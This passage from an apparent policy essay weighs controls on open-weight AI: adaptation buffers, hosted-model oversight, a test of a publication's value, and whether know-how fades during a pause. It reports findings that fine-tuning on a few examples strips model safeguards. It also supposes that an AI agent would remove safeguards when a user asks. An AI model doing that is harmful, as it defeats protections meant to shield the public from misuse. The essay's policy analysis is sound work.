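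The history of nuclear nonproliferation gives little encouragement. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* notes that nonproliferation took inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It was partly enforceable because nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is a physical bottleneck. A correction that fits in a few lines of code has no such bottleneck, so controls on chips are AI's closest equivalent to controls on uranium.

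### Using the delay before it ends

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner, a specialist in AI policy, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Toner argues that using this buffer well is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop the spread. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) adds that controlling the spread becomes harder as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. In cybersecurity, the buffer is currently about half a year. Defenders could use that time to find and repair weaknesses with the strongest closed models before anyone can download a model that exploits them.

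This policy doesn't depend on how much people can learn from a paper or a framework. A well-maintained framework shortens the buffer, but defenders have the same work to do with or without one. The hard part is funding and finishing that work while the danger is still hypothetical.

Safeguards on use are strongest when a company runs the model on its own machines. Shevlane describes how OpenAI's hosted service for GPT-3 let the company see what customers did and withdraw their access. Nobody can do this once people have downloaded a model.

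For downloaded models, protection has to be in the weights, and fine-tuning can remove it quickly. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that some techniques for making open-weight models resist misuse can be undone by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best methods for removing dangerous knowledge after training withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Leaving the dangerous text out of the original training data works better, and in one study it made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning the material later.

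*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so protection can only make removal sufficiently burdensome. That burden depends partly on the user's skill, and so on tacit knowledge. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) predicts that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, though it identifies highly motivated users as a concern. But agents can already fine-tune small models unaided in a few hours, and an agent that follows a request to remove safeguards supplies skill the user may lack.

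Limits on computing power depend less on skill, but *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that only very tight caps would dramatically slow the discovery of better methods. It recommended combining caps with other measures such as legal frameworks.

### Two ways for a regulator to be wrong

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that the risk from the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning these models takes expertise. That is a reasonable judgement today, but it will become wrong when a capable AI agent on rented machines can do the work. No particular event will mark the change, so a regulator may go on assuming that the need for expertise limits the risk after it no longer does.

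Regulators can measure some of this friction. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes how OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. On questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. The best models in the comparison came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. A similar test for agent training would be more informative, because agent training is done entirely on a computer.

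The opposite mistake is to restrict publications that added little. If a regulator had blocked the ByteDance post in September 2025, capable followers would still have known where to look, because Yao and colleagues had already published a simple correction. Such a mistake is hard to notice because nobody sees the research that would have built on the blocked publication.

One experiment could expose both mistakes. The regulator gives an AI agent a fixed computing budget and asks it to train a model, first with only the earlier literature and then with the new release as well. The value of the release is

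$$V=s_{\text{with}}-s_{\text{without}}$$

where each $s$ is the average score of the resulting model on private tasks. Suppose the agent reaches 40% with the earlier literature, 42% with the new paper and 58% with the paper and its code. Restricting the paper would then achieve almost nothing, whereas withholding the code might buy some time. If a stronger agent reaches 57% a few months later with the earlier literature alone, withholding the code no longer achieves anything either.

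The regulator would have to repeat the experiment with each new generation of agents. Tests on small models would also miss know-how that matters only in very large runs, so a low value of $V$ is weaker evidence about a frontier recipe than about a small-scale one. Events outside the laboratory could provide some of the missing evidence.

| Observation | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| A team with nobody from a leading company trains a long-running agent within its first few attempts | The friction has gone |
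| An AI agent keeps a large run stable with only the paper to guide it | The friction has gone |
| Another group publishes the withheld method within weeks | The restriction added little |
| Followers progress as fast after the restriction as before | The restriction added little |

The last observation is the least reliable, because followers may make up for missing papers with distillation or more computing power.

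The two mistakes also differ in how easily a government can correct them, because it can lift a restriction but can't recall a released framework or set of weights. This favours short restrictions with an end date on the few releases that score high on such a test and directly teach a dangerous skill, such as environments that train agents to attack networks. It doesn't justify general rules about papers.

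### Whether the know-how could be lost

MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that engineers could forget how to build nuclear weapons if they stopped for long enough. A government that wanted a long pause in AI development might hope that AI engineers would lose their skills in the same way.

American nuclear testing shows that a skill can fade quickly even when a government tries to keep it. Ritchie distinguishes weak decline, in which people stop using a technology but could easily start again, from strong decline, in which the materials and the people who understood them are gone. After testing ended in 1992, President Clinton required the Department of Energy to be able to test again within 24 to 36 months. The laboratories kept staff at the Nevada site, held exercises and maintained a list of retired specialists. A 2021 study by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory nevertheless concluded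 that the country would struggle to meet the deadline, because the teams had dispersed and most of the equipment was no longer used. John Hopkins, a retired associate director at Los Alamos, said that testing would have to be "reinvented".

AI know-how should last much better. Archived code still decays, as R2E-Gym reports for old projects. A recipe like LoongSage's also depends on exact versions of other programs and on particular processors, which will eventually fail or disappear from the market. But an archive can include the other programs too, and agents are getting good at making old software run again. A trained agent's skills are also stored in its weights, so anyone with the weights and a suitable machine can use the agent after ten years as easily as after one.

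A pause would therefore probably cause only a weak decline in know-how. The know-how would disappear only if the thousands of people who have copies of the code, logs and models all deleted them. Scher's list accordingly includes measures to stop anyone from developing or spreading AI systems that can do AI research. The know-how most at risk is the judgement that only a few teams have gained from very large training runs. It could be lost if a company closed, though another company with enough processors could regain it by learning from its own failed runs.

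Engineers who leave the monitoring of training runs to agents may lose the ability to tell when the agents are wrong. Some American weapons designers ran the same risk with their computer codes during the pause in testing that began in 1958. A company could guard against this loss by having its engineers diagnose some failed runs without help, much as the Nevada staff held exercises, but the American experience suggests that exercises alone may not be enough.
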